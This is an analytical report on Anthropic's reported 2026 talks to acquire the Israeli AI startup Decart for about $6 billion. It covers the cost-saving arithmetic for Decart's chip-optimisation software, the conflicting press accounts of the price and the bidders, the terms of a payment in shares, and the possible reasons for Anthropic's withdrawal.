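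At a price of $6 billion, the results are:

| Yearly computing spend | Share improved | Lasts one year | Lasts two years | Lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22.4 billion | one half | 2.15 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| $39.5 billion | one half | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| $39.5 billion | 27 percent | 2.31 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| $69.8 billion (payments due within 12 months) | one half | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

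At the third-quarter rate of spending, DOS would have had to beat Anthropic's own software by 18 percent for two years, or by 11 percent for three. The calculation leaves out the pay of Decart's staff and the months needed to adapt the software to Claude, both of which would raise the required gain. It also assumes constant spending, but Anthropic's spending was growing very fast, which would lower the required gain.

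The advantage would probably shrink each year as Anthropic's engineers and the chip makers improved their own software. Suppose the gain started at 1.3 and fell to 1.15 in the second year and 1.05 in the third. At the third-quarter rate of spending, the savings would total $8.1 billion, well above the $6 billion price. If the gain started at 1.1, fell to 1.05 and then disappeared, they would total $2.7 billion, less than half the price. On cost savings alone, the purchase made sense only if DOS was well ahead of what Anthropic already had, or if spending kept rising steeply.

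### Extra output and the lower bill

Anthropic often can't stop paying for chips it no longer needs, although the formula assumes it can. Franzen reports that Anthropic's infrastructure contracts can require payments for years, even for capacity it does not use. If DOS freed 9 percent of the chips in a data centre that Anthropic had already agreed to pay for, the bill that year would stay the same. Anthropic would benefit only if it used those chips for other work.

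Franzen also reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. Anthropic can then be unable to buy what it needs even with billions of dollars to spend. Software that gets 10 percent more work from each chip would add capacity without the wait for more chips.

The value of the extra output depends on how Anthropic would otherwise have obtained it. According to the amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. That was about half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic named this spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations as main causes of the swing from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million operating loss.

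DOS would have been most valuable as a replacement for this expensive short-term capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term capacity cost 50 percent more than long-term capacity for the same amount of computing. A gain of 1.1 on half of Anthropic's work would then have let it drop about $560 million of short-term rental in the quarter, or $2.2 billion a year. At the average price of Anthropic's computing, the same gain is worth $1.8 billion a year.

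The value could be much higher if Anthropic was turning customers away and could not rent more chips at any price. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. If it could serve 10 percent more tokens and sell them all at the same prices, it would take in an extra $6.8 billion a year, more than the $6 billion it bid for Decart. The same gain would cut the cost of serving existing customers by only about $1 billion.

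That is a ceiling, and the third-quarter results suggest that Anthropic was some way below it. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors' (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, customers were leaving or holding back for reasons that more chips would not have fixed. Anthropic also rented $5 billion of capacity at short notice, so by then it could get more chips if it paid enough. The short-term rental price is therefore a better guide to what extra output was worth in the summer than the revenue from selling it.

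Anthropic could also have given the freed chips to its researchers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop", in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this would value extra research computing at more than its rental price, though it is hard to estimate that value in dollars.

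### The argument from the stock-market listing

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn*, saw the bid as a way to get costs under control before investors could inspect Anthropic's accounts. Cheap Chinese models were undercutting Western companies, and investors had become wary of computing bills with no obvious limit. Dina also counted at least four smaller acquisitions by Anthropic earlier in the year.

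The timing makes this hard to believe as a main motive. Anthropic opened its accounts to investors in October, about ten weeks after the talks became public, and engineers could hardly have adapted DOS to Claude and moved a large part of the company's work onto it in that time. The effect on the accounts would also have been modest. Sacra calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 times computing expense in the second quarter to 1.72 times in the third. A 1.1-fold gain on half the work would have raised the third-quarter figure to about 1.80. Returning to 2.08 would have required saving $1.7 billion in one quarter, or a gain of about 1.5-fold on the same half.

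Lower costs would have helped more with pricing. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A gain of 1.1 on half the work would have saved about $450 million a quarter, enough to cover about 75% of that reduction.

### What Anthropic's engineers already had

Anthropic spends $39 billion a year on computing, so it has good reason to employ skilled performance engineers, and judging by its accounts, it probably does. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135 percent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while revenue rose 1,300 percent. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80, up from about $1.10. Better software can explain only part of this. Anthropic may also have sold more of its expensive models, kept its reserved chips busier,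 or moved work to cheaper hardware. Even so, it would be unlikely to have figures like these if it had missed easy savings.

How much DOS could add depends largely on how good Anthropic's existing software is. Decart's figure for utilisation on Trainium is 80 percent. If that is accurate and DOS could match it on Anthropic's work, which is a generous assumption, utilisation would rise by a factor of 2 from a starting point of 40 percent, 1.23 from 65 percent, and 1.07 from 75 percent. Only the first two gains would repay $6 billion within three years at the third-quarter rate.

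Anthropic would have had some idea of its own numbers before making an offer, so it presumably expected a worthwhile gain. But it could only have tested that properly by running DOS on its own models, which a company would normally do during due diligence.

The two companies' software also does mostly different jobs. Anthropic's orchestration layer sends work to the chips that suit it best, and DOS makes the work run faster on those chips. Anthropic could use both, and a tool that quickly adapted a new model to every chip would give the orchestration layer more options. DOS overlaps mainly with the work of the engineers who write Anthropic's kernels and serving software.

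### Kernels written by AI

Anthropic could also have used Claude for some of this work. Kernel writing suits AI models because a computer can check the result. An engineer supplies a slow but correct version of an operation, and the model writes a faster one. A test program compiles the new version, compares its output with the original's on many inputs, and times it on the chip. The model then uses the timings to write another version. It can try hundreds of versions overnight, which costs far less than a faster kernel saves when it runs on hundreds of thousands of chips.

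A kernel produced this way can pass its tests and still fail on an input size the tests left out, or round numbers in a way that slightly harms the model's answers. A faster kernel also does little for delays elsewhere, such as chips waiting for one another. Shan and colleagues found that unfamiliar patterns still need an expert.

Anthropic uses Claude heavily in its own engineering. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Sacra cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's 15-person custom-chip team uses Claude for design. The PitchBook figures measure how much code Anthropic produces, and that code could still contain slow kernels. They are good evidence that Anthropic's performance engineers had strong tools,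 but weaker evidence that those engineers had caught up with Decart.

Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its amended prospectus, expects it may "imminently" meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models. If AI was about to speed up Anthropic's research that much, it would probably speed up kernel work too, since that is among the easiest research to test automatically.

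In the break-even calculation, this mostly affects how long Decart's lead would last. If AI let Anthropic's engineers catch up in one year instead of three, the gain needed at the third-quarter rate would rise from 1.11 to 1.44. Decart's engineers can use AI too, so their lead would not necessarily disappear. But work that AI does well becomes cheap for everyone, so a buyer should pay less for it.

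### Licensing the software or hiring engineers

Anthropic could have licensed the software instead of buying the company, since Decart already licensed it to AI labs. A licence at $200 million a year, more than double the "tens of millions" that Calcalist reported for Decart's entire chip business in 2025, would have cost $600 million over three years, a tenth of the purchase price. If the software had improved half of Anthropic's work by 1 percent, the gain would have paid for the licence at the third-quarter rate of spending.

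So the size of the saving does not explain why Anthropic would want to own Decart. Ownership would have to give Anthropic something worth another $5 billion or so that a licence could not provide.

Secrecy is one possibility. To tune software closely to Claude, Decart's engineers would need details of its inner workings that Anthropic does not publish. Decart was also selling to other AI labs and working closely with Amazon. Anthropic already worries about this kind of exposure. Forlini quotes its warning that cloud suppliers, which are also competitors, may "gain insight" into its business. Even if a contract barred outside engineers from passing on secrets, they could still use what they had learned when working for the next customer.

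Owning Decart would also have protected Anthropic from losing access to DOS. Tal Shahaf, a reporter for the Israeli news site Ynet, names Nvidia, Google, Amazon and SpaceX as other companies competing for Decart (*When Elon Musk Said "Wow"*, 2026, in Hebrew). All four supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. If one of them bought Decart, Anthropic might still benefit from better software on that supplier's chips. But a chip maker would have little reason to keep improving DOS for its competitors' chips, and Anthropic can bargain better with its suppliers when it can move work between them.

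Denying DOS to other AI labs was probably worth less. Several groups have published similar methods, and Nvidia gives away its own optimisations because they help sell GPUs. A lab that lost access to DOS would face some delay and expense but could get much of the same speed in other ways.

The strongest argument for buying Decart was its team. Few engineers can tune a whole system across several makes of chip, and Decart's had already learned to work together. One source told Doan and colleagues at Bloomberg that Decart's live video was a sign of high-quality infrastructure talent. That inference is reasonable even for a buyer with no interest in video, because a system that has to finish every frame on time can't do much unnecessary work.

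Anthropic could have tried to hire such people one at a time. Forty engineers at $5 million a year each would have cost $600 million over three years, the same as the imagined licence. But Anthropic would have had to find them, and they would have arrived without Decart's code. The founders, who owned most of the company, were also unlikely to leave it for a salary. Buying Decart would have brought everyone in at once, which mattered if the chip shortage would be worst over the next year or two.

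Shahaf wrote that Anthropic intended to move a significant part of its activity to Israel and put Decart's staff at the centre of its effort to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Bloomberg's source expected a much smaller role for the team, within the inference and performance organisation. If Shahaf is right, Anthropic wanted more than savings on computing, and the break-even calculation leaves out part of what it was prepared to pay for. But Shahaf was writing while Israeli media expected the deal to be signed soon, and the smaller role fits better with what Decart had built.

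Shahaf also reports that the founders would have received most of their money in Anthropic shares. This would have given them a reason to stay and left Anthropic more cash for chips, but Anthropic was hardly short of cash. At its third-quarter rate, it spent $6 billion on computing about every eight weeks, and Sacra puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September.

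### The rest of Decart

Anthropic would also have had to decide what to do with Decart's world models. Globes suggested that they could help Anthropic enter robotics, autonomous vehicles and other areas where it was weak. But Globes also reported in the same article that Decart's video products had struggled to earn stable revenue, so the company changed them often. The products also need accelerators to run, and Globes put Decart's spending on rented computing at tens of millions of dollars. That is small by Anthropic's standards, but it would be odd to buy a company to relieve a chip shortage and then use chips to keep its video business going.

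Closing that business would also have had drawbacks. Dean Leitersdorf had spent the summer saying he wanted to be in the live video market, and some of the engineers Anthropic valued had presumably joined Decart to build live video.

Globes also expected Anthropic to sell the optimisation software to businesses that use several makes of chip. This fits poorly with how Anthropic earns its money. According to Sacra, usage charges made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. A customer who pays for Claude by the token doesn't have to choose a chip, so Anthropic would have had to build a separate business selling infrastructure software, partly to companies that run its competitors' models.

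## How the bid took shape in August 2026

Nearly everything known about the terms of the bid came out between 10 and 17 August. Neither Anthropic nor Decart confirmed any of it. Reporters relied on unnamed people, and the Israeli business papers often offered only a phrase such as "according to estimates" as a source. Their accounts differ on the price, who was bidding, and Nvidia's role.

### The first reports

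Two Israeli papers broke the news on Monday 10 August. Calcalist's *Israeli AI startup Decart nearing $6 billion sale, Musk’s SpaceX circling* put the price at $6 billion to $7 billion and reported that the two sides had advanced drafts of a contract and could sign it within a week. It also reported that Nvidia had been close to buying Decart when another giant company made an offer and the founders switched to it. The talks were taking place in the United States, and Decart declined to comment.

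Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) gave a lower price, about $5 billion, and still counted Nvidia among the likely bidders. It quoted market sources familiar with Decart who questioned whether anyone really meant to buy the company, given its low sales and change of product focus. They thought its engineers were a bigger attraction than its products. Neither Decart nor Nvidia responded to Globes.

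Calcalist published its story first. NEWSru.co.il's *Decart Turned Down Nvidia for a "Larger Investor"* (2026, in Russian) summarised it at 08:48, more than an hour and a half before Globes' English article appeared. Globes may have had older information. If Nvidia first offered about $5 billion and another company then offered $6 billion or more, both papers could have been right about different stages of the sale.

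Neither of them named Anthropic as a possible buyer.

### SpaceX and the other names

Calcalist's headline suggested that the new bidder was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company xAI earlier in the year. The article offered little evidence for this beyond speculation from "several high-tech sources" and some circumstantial links. Musk had posted "wow" after trying Oasis in 2024, had stayed in touch with Dean Leitersdorf since then, and was close to Shaun Maguire, the Sequoia partner who had backed Decart from its seed round. SpaceX also had money to spend. It had just raised $75 billion on the stock market and bought Cursor, an AI coding startup, for $60 billion.

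Musk replied "fake news" to a post on X about the story. Globes covered his reply on 11 August and pointed out that Calcalist's article had also named Amazon and Nebius, a cloud company, as possible buyers. It is unclear whether Musk was denying a bid, denying any interest, or just objecting to the headline.

Two days later, Calcalist's *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion* took him to mean that SpaceX would not buy Decart, but added that people involved in Decart's negotiations had insisted SpaceX was interested. They are stronger sources than the "high-tech sources" who speculated in the first article, but anyone selling a company benefits if other bidders think Musk wants it too.

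The evidence for the other reported bidders is no better. Calcalist cited "estimates" in naming Amazon and Nebius, and said Amazon had historically been reluctant to pay very large sums for companies. On 14 August, Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) described an auction involving Amazon, SpaceX and Nebius. The article named no source, did not mention Anthropic, and gave the same $6 billion to $7 billion range as Calcalist's first story, so it was probably repeating Israeli reports.

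The evidence of Google's interest is weaker still. On 16 August Calcalist suggested that news of the sale might have prompted Google to look at Decart. A day later Shahaf listed Google among the companies that had been in the race. Nobody reported an offer from Google, or a price from any of these four companies. Amazon later bought Decart's technology, but that is little evidence that it was bidding in August.

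### Bloomberg and Reuters name Anthropic

By 13 August, Bloomberg and Reuters had both reported that Anthropic was the buyer in talks. Their reports are the best sourced of that month. Bloomberg spoke to several people familiar with the negotiations, put the price at about $6 billion, and warned that the talks could still fall through. Both companies declined to comment.

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters seems to have reported how Anthropic would pay. The talks they described also sound less advanced than those Calcalist had reported three days earlier. According to Calcalist, Bloomberg described the talks as at an early stage, which is hard to reconcile with a contract that was supposedly days from signature. Either the advanced drafts belonged to a different negotiation or one set of sources was overstating progress. Calcalist nonetheless presented the Bloomberg and Reuters stories as confirming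 its own. They did confirm that Decart was for sale at about that price, but Calcalist's first story had pointed readers towards the wrong company.

Calcalist reported that, the week before, Anthropic had said it was hiring engineers to work on custom chips and on models designed to make Claude run faster. So it was already building the kind of expertise that Decart would have brought.

Other outlets quickly repeated the story, sometimes with more certainty. Globes wrote that Decart was "about to be acquired". IntelliNews' *Anthropic joins race to acquire Israel's Decart AI for $6bn* (2026) credited Israeli media and described Anthropic as joining Nvidia, Amazon and SpaceX in the race. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to how many reporters had their own sources.

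### Six billion dollars or seven

On 16 August the reported price went up. Golan Hazani and Sophie Shulman of Calcalist wrote, in a Hebrew article on Ynet, that Anthropic was in advanced talks at a valuation of about $7 billion and that Decart would become the base for its first development centre in Israel. Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal after beating Nvidia* gave more of the terms in English:

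- Anthropic would pay mostly in its own shares.
- The two sides were exchanging advanced drafts but had signed nothing.
- Decart had hired Catalyst, a small investment bank, to advise it.
- They could sign in September, before Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Calcalist rated the chances of a deal by early September as high. It also suggested that the purchase might have helped delay Anthropic's prospectus, though that seems unlikely to have been a big factor. US rules generally require a company to include the accounts of a business it is buying only when the purchase is large compared with the buyer, and Decart would have cost well under 1 percent of Anthropic's value.

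That same evening, Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026) gave $6 billion as the most Anthropic would pay. Shahaf used $7 billion the next day. The Jewish Press' *Israeli AI Startup Decart Nears $7 Billion Sale to Anthropic* (2026), a summary from 24 August, presented this as a price rise within days. But Globes reported the $6 billion ceiling after Calcalist reported $7 billion, so the order of the articles doesn't support that. The $6 billion figure is better supported, because Bloomberg was still using it when the talks ended in September, and Globes then described an agreement in principle at the same price.

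A payment in shares may account for some of the difference, because its dollar value depends on Anthropic's share price. Suppose Anthropic offered $300 million in cash and $5.7 billion in shares, based on the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round. That package would be worth $6.2 billion at the valuation of about $1 trillion that Calcalist reported from later private trades. For it to reach $7 billion, Anthropic would have to be worth about $1.13 trillion. The higher figure might also include payments to keep Decart's staff, or it might be wrong.

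The premium over Decart's May valuation of about $4 billion depends on which report is right:

| Reported price | Bidder | Reported by | Premium over $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $5 billion | unnamed, perhaps Nvidia | Globes, 10 August | 25% |
| $6 billion to $7 billion | unnamed | Calcalist, 10 August | 50% to 75% |
| About $6 billion | Anthropic | Doan and colleagues, 13 August | 50% |
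| About $7 billion | Anthropic | Calcalist, 16 August | 75% |
| $7 billion to $8 billion | Nvidia | Globes, 16 August | 75% to 100% |

Calcalist described its $7 billion figure as "roughly 50%" above the May valuation, but a 50 percent premium corresponds to $6 billion. Investors who put in $300 million in May would have received about $450 million from a $6 billion sale three months later. Calcalist called this a substantial return, but a modest multiple for a company talked about as Israel's next technology giant.

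### What happened with Nvidia

Globes reported on 16 August that Nvidia had offered an estimated $7 billion to $8 billion and that Decart's founders had turned it down for Anthropic's smaller bid. If so, Decart's owners gave up at least $1 billion in headline price because they thought Anthropic's offer was better. But Simply Wall St wrote that Nvidia had "exited" the talks, which suggests that Nvidia made the decision. In that case, the owners may not have been able to choose the higher offer.

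Calcalist's articles don't settle this, because they contradict each other. On 10 and 13 August, Calcalist wrote that the Nvidia talks had collapsed after higher offers emerged. On 16 August, it wrote that Nvidia was believed to have offered more than Anthropic, partly because it was already an investor. Both versions could be true if the bids changed, for example if Nvidia was outbid at $5 billion and returned with $7 billion or more. Or the "higher" offer may have been higher only if the sellers assumed that Anthropic's shares would rise. No outlet reported either explanation.

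The evidence favours Globes's account that Decart ended the talks. Calcalist also describes Decart as the side that turned away, and its *What made Anthropic walk away from the $6 billion Decart deal?* repeated in September that Nvidia had reportedly been ready to pay more. Simply Wall St's version rests on one word in a stock commentary with no named source.

The figure of $7 billion to $8 billion is much less certain. Globes gave it as an estimate without saying whose it was. A story about a rejected higher offer also helps the seller, because it makes $6 billion look cheap to other bidders. Nvidia has not given its side. It probably negotiated seriously, and the founders probably chose Anthropic over it, but how much money they gave up is unknown.

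### Why a smaller offer in shares could be worth more

Globes reported that Anthropic would pay only a few hundred million dollars in cash and the rest in shares. At the time, people in the market were talking about Anthropic listing at a valuation of $2 trillion, roughly double its May valuation. If Anthropic valued its shares at the May price, Decart's owners would have received them at about half the price they hoped for on the stock market.

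The next table assumes $300 million in cash and $5.7 billion in Anthropic shares, priced at a company valuation of $965 billion. It does not account for shares that Anthropic might issue later, which would reduce each holder's percentage stake.

| Anthropic's valuation when the owners sell | Value of the whole offer | Value of the founders' 64% |
|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | $4.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
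| $965 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $1.22 trillion | $7.5 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $9.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| $2 trillion | $12.1 billion | $7.8 billion |

Anthropic's valuation would have needed to rise by about 26 percent for its offer to match $7.5 billion from Nvidia, the middle of Globes' range. That must have looked achievable in August. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown by more than a third since the May funding round, so the valuation from that round was already out of date.

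Anthropic's negotiators knew that too, and could have insisted on a higher share price. If they had priced the shares at a $2 trillion valuation, the owners would have received fewer than half as many. The offer would then have been worth $6 billion after a listing at $2 trillion and $4.6 billion after one at $1.5 trillion, and Nvidia's offer would have been clearly better financially. The case for Anthropic's shares therefore depends heavily on the share price Anthropic would have used, which nobody reported.

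Shares also carry risks that cash doesn't. A listing can be delayed or go badly, and existing shareholders usually can't sell until several months after it. Large investment funds can absorb a loss on one holding more easily than founders whose wealth is nearly all in one company. The cash part of the bid would have reduced the founders' risk, though. If Anthropic had paid $300 million in cash and the owners had shared it in proportion to their stakes, the three founders would have received about $64 million each before tax.

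How Nvidia planned to pay is also unknown. Nvidia is a listed company, so its shares would have been easy to sell, but a payment in stock would still have exposed the recipients to changes in its share price.

Paying in shares would have saved Anthropic cash but given Decart's owners part of any later rise in Anthropic's value. If Anthropic had paid with $5.7 billion of shares, priced at the May valuation, and that valuation had then doubled, its existing shareholders would have given up about $11.4 billion of stock for Decart. Managers who expect their company's share price to double have a good reason to pay cash, especially when the company has plenty.

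Money was probably only part of the appeal to the founders. Calcalist reported that they and Sequoia, Decart's largest investor, believed Anthropic was the best company to take Decart into its next stage. Nvidia already had large operations in Israel, but Anthropic had no development centre there, so Decart would have become the start of one. Leitersdorf had long said he wanted to put Israel on the map in AI. Shahaf says a promise from Anthropic decided the race. This was probably the reported plan to move a significant part of Anthropic's work to Israel.

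### What the founders stood to receive

Globes, citing industry estimates, put the three founders' combined stake at about 64 percent, the same as Shah's figure, and Shahaf gave more than 60 percent. At $6 billion, 64 percent is $3.84 billion, or $1.28 billion each if the founders held equal stakes. At $7 billion, it is $4.48 billion, or about $1.5 billion each, which matches Shahaf's figure. Globes gave a range of $1 billion to $1.5 billion each, perhaps because it did not know how the founders had divided the shares.

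Globes also expected the main outside investors to share more than $2 billion. But the founders' 64 percent would leave only $2.16 billion of a $6 billion price for everyone else, so employees would have received very little for their shares and options. Startups normally set aside a good deal more than that for employees. The founders' holding may therefore have been somewhat below 64 percent once options are included, or the estimate for the investors may have been too high.

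Taxes would have made a payment in shares difficult for the founders. Globes assumed that they would pay Israel's top capital gains tax rate of 30 percent and a surtax of up to 5 percent. On $3.84 billion, that is about $1.34 billion. Their part of a $300 million cash payment would have been $192 million, too little to cover the tax, and their shares would have been hard to sell because the company was private.

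Israeli law lets sellers who meet certain conditions postpone the tax until they sell the shares they have received, according to Racheli Guz-Lavi, a tax lawyer quoted by Globes. They would still pay tax on any cash when the company is sold. A deferral would have made Anthropic's offer more attractive, since the whole $3.84 billion could have stayed invested, while up to 35 percent of an all-cash payment would have gone to tax immediately. It is not known whether the founders had applied for a deferral.

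The sale of the cybersecurity company Wiz to Google, which created Israel's previous group of technology billionaires, avoided these complications because Google paid the founders entirely in cash. Globes reported that each of the four founders was believed to have received just under $2 billion.

### Anthropic's earlier purchases

Anthropic had little experience of large acquisitions. It first bought a company outright in December 2025, as *ServiceNow’s $1 Billion-Plus Acquisition Aimed at Winning Agent War* (Pau, 2025) noted. The company, Bun, makes software for running programs written in the programming language JavaScript. Anthropic's coding tool already depended on Bun's software. The price was never disclosed.

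In early 2026, Anthropic bought Vercept, a small startup building AI that could operate a computer for a user. Dataconomy reported that three of its co-founders, Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick, would join Anthropic and two others, Oren Etzioni and Matt Deitke, would not. Etzioni, who was also an investor, complained publicly that Vercept was "throwing in the towel" despite its technical progress, and argued on LinkedIn with its lead investor. People could have made a similar complaint about Decart, whose founders had also been promising to build something much bigger.

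The closest comparison on price is Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup with fewer than ten people, which Anthropic reportedly bought for $400 million in spring 2026. Decart would have cost 15 times as much, but the prices per person were similar. Coefficient Bio's price works out to more than $40 million per person, and Decart's to $45 million by Shah's count of 133 employees or $60 million by Calcalist's count of about 100.

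Anthropic had already shown that it would pay tens of millions of dollars per person for a specialist team, but it hadn't absorbed a company of Decart's size. A team of ten can join an existing department within weeks, whereas Decart had more than 100 people, offices in three cities, outside customers and a video business. Anthropic also had to integrate the smaller purchases that Dina counted while preparing for a stock-market listing.

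### Terms that nobody reported

Several normally important terms never became public, including whether Decart had agreed to exclusivity, a seller's promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period. A buyer usually asks for this before spending money on due diligence, so Anthropic may well have had it. But Calcalist was still discussing Google and SpaceX as alternatives on 16 August, when the drafts were supposedly advanced, so either Decart was free to talk to them or the newspaper didn't know about an exclusivity agreement.

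Nobody reported a break fee either, which is a payment one side owes the other if it abandons a deal. Companies normally agree on one in the final contract. If Anthropic never signed that contract, Decart probably had no right to compensation beyond any promised in a preliminary agreement.

The most important unknown is the price at which Anthropic would have valued its shares. It is also unknown how long the founders would have had to stay to receive all their shares, when they could have sold them, and what would have happened to Lucy and Oasis. Any of these could have changed the real value of the offer by more than the difference between $6 billion and $7 billion.

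Neither company announced a signed agreement, and no outlet reported one. According to Globes, the deal got as far as advanced due diligence and an agreement in principle. Such an agreement usually leaves either side free to withdraw, even when they have agreed on a price.

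## The withdrawal and its possible reasons

Bloomberg's short report of 7 September seems to have given no reason for Anthropic's decision. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah published it in Arabic the next morning, under Bloomberg's name, as *Anthropic Backs Out of Acquiring Decart for $6 Billion* (2026). In that version, unnamed people familiar with the matter said Anthropic had considered the purchase, carried out due diligence and then decided against it. One of them added that the two companies might still look for other ways to work together. Both companies declined to comment. According to the English original, as quoted by Gizmodo, Anthropic "performed due diligence on Decart, but ultimately walked away."

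The Arabic text may be an abridgement. But The Next Web's *Anthropic has walked away from its $6bn Decart deal, Bloomberg reports* also states that nobody involved had explained the decision. It adds that the reporting did not show whether Anthropic objected to the price or to something it found. Reuters, whose story appeared in The Standard, could not immediately verify Bloomberg's account and got no reply from either company outside business hours.

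### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets soon added details that Bloomberg's sources had apparently not given, such as how long the talks lasted. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI* reported months of talks, while *Anthropic Abandons $6 Billion Acquisition of Decart* (2026, in Chinese), from the Chinese finance site JRJ, reported that the companies were in contact for less than four weeks.

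JRJ seems to have counted the length of the talks from the day they became public. Bloomberg named Anthropic by 13 August, 25 days before it reported the withdrawal, but on 10 August Calcalist had already described advanced drafts of a contract with an unnamed buyer. If that buyer was Anthropic, the talks lasted more than four weeks. They could have lasted "months", but nobody has reported when they started.

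Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* attributes a list of possible reasons to Bloomberg: Anthropic was not impressed enough by the technology, realised it could build something similar or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, or found the business too small. None of these reasons appears in the Arabic version. The next day, the same newspaper published an analysis, Assaf Gilead's *They Chose Anthropic* (2026, in Hebrew), whose standfirst attributes its possible reasons to people in the industry. The list in the English article probably came from similar conversations, so it shouldn't be treated as Bloomberg's reporting.

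Globes also cites Bloomberg as reporting that the companies had signed a letter of intent, which sets out the main terms of a deal before the full contract. The Arabic version doesn't mention one, but a letter of intent would be normal at this stage and fits the agreement in principle that Globes had described earlier.

The claims about possible cooperation also grew stronger. Bloomberg cited one person who said the companies "may" work together. CTech's *Anthropic drops plans to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart* turned this into the companies' "willingness" to continue exploring cooperation. Globes suggested that Anthropic could become a customer of Decart or an investor in it, examples that appear to be its own.

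Bloomberg's sources had said only that the decision came after the examination. Calcalist inferred the most from this, writing that Anthropic had "suddenly discovered something it did not like", and spent most of its article asking what that could have been. But a buyer can find exactly what it expected and still decide that it doesn't want the company.

### What a buyer examines

None of these reports describes Anthropic's examination of Decart. Decart's sales cannot justify the price, so a buyer would normally concentrate on its technology.

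The obvious test is to run the same version of Claude on the same chips, at the same numerical precision and with the same limit on response time, first with Anthropic's software and then with DOS. Dividing the second output by the first gives the gain. Anthropic's engineers would have had to repeat this on each make of chip. Suppose DOS raised output by a factor of 1.3 on Trainium, 1.1 on TPUs and 1.05 on Nvidia GPUs, and that Anthropic spent 30, 30 and 40 percent of its computing budget on them. The saving would be:

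0.3 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) + 0.3 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1) + 0.4 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.05) = 11.6 percent

That is an overall gain of 1.13, much less than the best result on a single chip. These numbers are invented, but they show why Decart's Trainium figures could be accurate and still disappoint a buyer that uses three kinds of chip.

The gain can also shrink as the number of chips grows. If chips spend 10 percent of their time waiting for one another and DOS makes the other 90 percent run 1.5 times as fast, the whole system becomes 1.43 times as fast. On a larger system where waiting takes 40 percent of the time, the same improvement makes the whole system only 1.25 times as fast. Decart's methods for overlapping communication with computation could reduce this loss, but Anthropic would have had to test them at close to its own scale to find out.

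Such tests are awkward before a sale because either Decart's engineers have to see details of Claude or Anthropic's have to see Decart's code, and the deal may still fall through. The companies can use an open model instead of Claude, or limit access to a few people who do no related work, but both precautions make the test less informative. Time was probably short as well, since Decart says that moving a model to a new chip takes a few weeks. Anthropic may have tried DOS on only one or two kinds of chip before it decided.

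Lawyers would have checked that Decart owned its code. Universities commonly claim rights in doctoral students' inventions, and both Leitersdorf brothers earned their doctorates at the Technion. Orian was also still in the army when the company began. A careful buyer would want written confirmation that neither the Technion nor the Israeli state had a claim on DOS. It would also look for open-source components whose licences could require Decart to publish its own code. None of the September reports mentions such a problem.

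Even when a company's accounts are in order, its customer contracts may let customers leave if the company is sold, or promise them exclusive use of certain work. Decart's arrangement with Amazon would have deserved the closest reading, because Decart had tuned its models for Amazon's chips and Amazon might have had rights in the results. Decart's customers also included other AI labs, which might not have wanted to depend on software owned by Anthropic.

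The buyer would also interview key engineers about whether they planned to stay, and work out the tax due on the sale and any later reorganisation.

A letter of intent normally binds the two sides only on matters such as confidentiality, and Globes notes that Anthropic could withdraw at that stage without paying Decart a penalty. Withdrawing is much harder once a buyer signs the final contract. Elon Musk signed a contract to buy Twitter in April 2022, tried to back out in July, and completed the purchase in October after the company sued him. Anthropic therefore had good reason to settle even fairly small doubts before signing, so its late withdrawal is weak evidence of a serious fault in Decart.

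### The proposed explanations

Only one published explanation comes from people with a reported connection to either company. The others are guesses by journalists or market participants, though some are reasonable.

| Proposed reason | Proposed by | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| The founders refused to move to San Francisco | Globes | sources close to Decart |
| The technology disappointed, perhaps at large scale | Calcalist, Globes | speculation |
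| Anthropic could build something similar itself | Calcalist, Globes | speculation |
| The price was too high | The Next Web, JRJ | inference from the May valuation |
| The founders might not stay committed | Calcalist | speculation |
| Qatar's investment in Anthropic | Calcalist | speculation |
| The coming stock-market listing | Globes, JRJ, The Next Web | market talk and inference from the timing |

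### A move to San Francisco

Sources close to Decart told Globes that Anthropic liked the technology but wanted to move the company's centre of operations to San Francisco. Under Anthropic's plan, the roughly 100 people at the Israeli development centre would move to California through individual agreements. Anthropic may also have wanted to transfer the intellectual property. The founders preferred to stay in Tel Aviv and refused.

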